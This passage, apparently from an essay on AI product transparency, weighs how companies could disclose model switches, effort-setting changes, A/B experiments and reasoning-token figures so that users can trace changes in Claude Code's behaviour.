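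When a product switches models for safety reasons, a detailed receipt could help attackers or upset someone in distress, as visible safeguards could. In such cases, the receipt could name the model but leave out the reason. Claude's notices already disclose more than that for flagged requests, which suggests that the risk of naming the model is manageable.

A dated log of changes to effort settings is easier to provide, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish most of one. To help users trace a change in behavior to its cause, each entry would need to give the old and new values, the date and every affected plan. The March and April entries for Claude Code did not provide all of these together. A log would have been enough for many of the programmers who complained that spring, because they knew roughly when their results had got worse, but it does little for someone with a single strange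 answer.

An individual user also learns very little from a notice that an experiment is running. If the test covers 5% of accounts, a user who reads the notice still has a 95% chance of not being in it. The notice is more useful to people comparing experiences on a forum, because it could explain why their experiences differ. Telling users afterwards which group they were in would help each user more, since they could check the test dates against their own work.

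The best option for a proper test is to fix the model and effort level, which Claude Code users can do by entering a full model name and setting the effort. Anthropic can still change the system prompt, as it did in April 2026, so a careful tester would also have to record the version of Claude Code.

Publishing token figures regularly would address Maier's complaint most directly. Each month, the company would run a fixed set of tasks at every effort level and publish the average number of reasoning tokens and the scores. An average over users' real messages would be less useful, because it would also change whenever people asked harder or easier questions. Readers would have to trust the company's numbers for the chat product, though developers could run the same tasks through the developer interface and compare the results. The scores matter as much as the token counts, since a fall in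 tokens with steady scores may only mean that the model has become more efficient.
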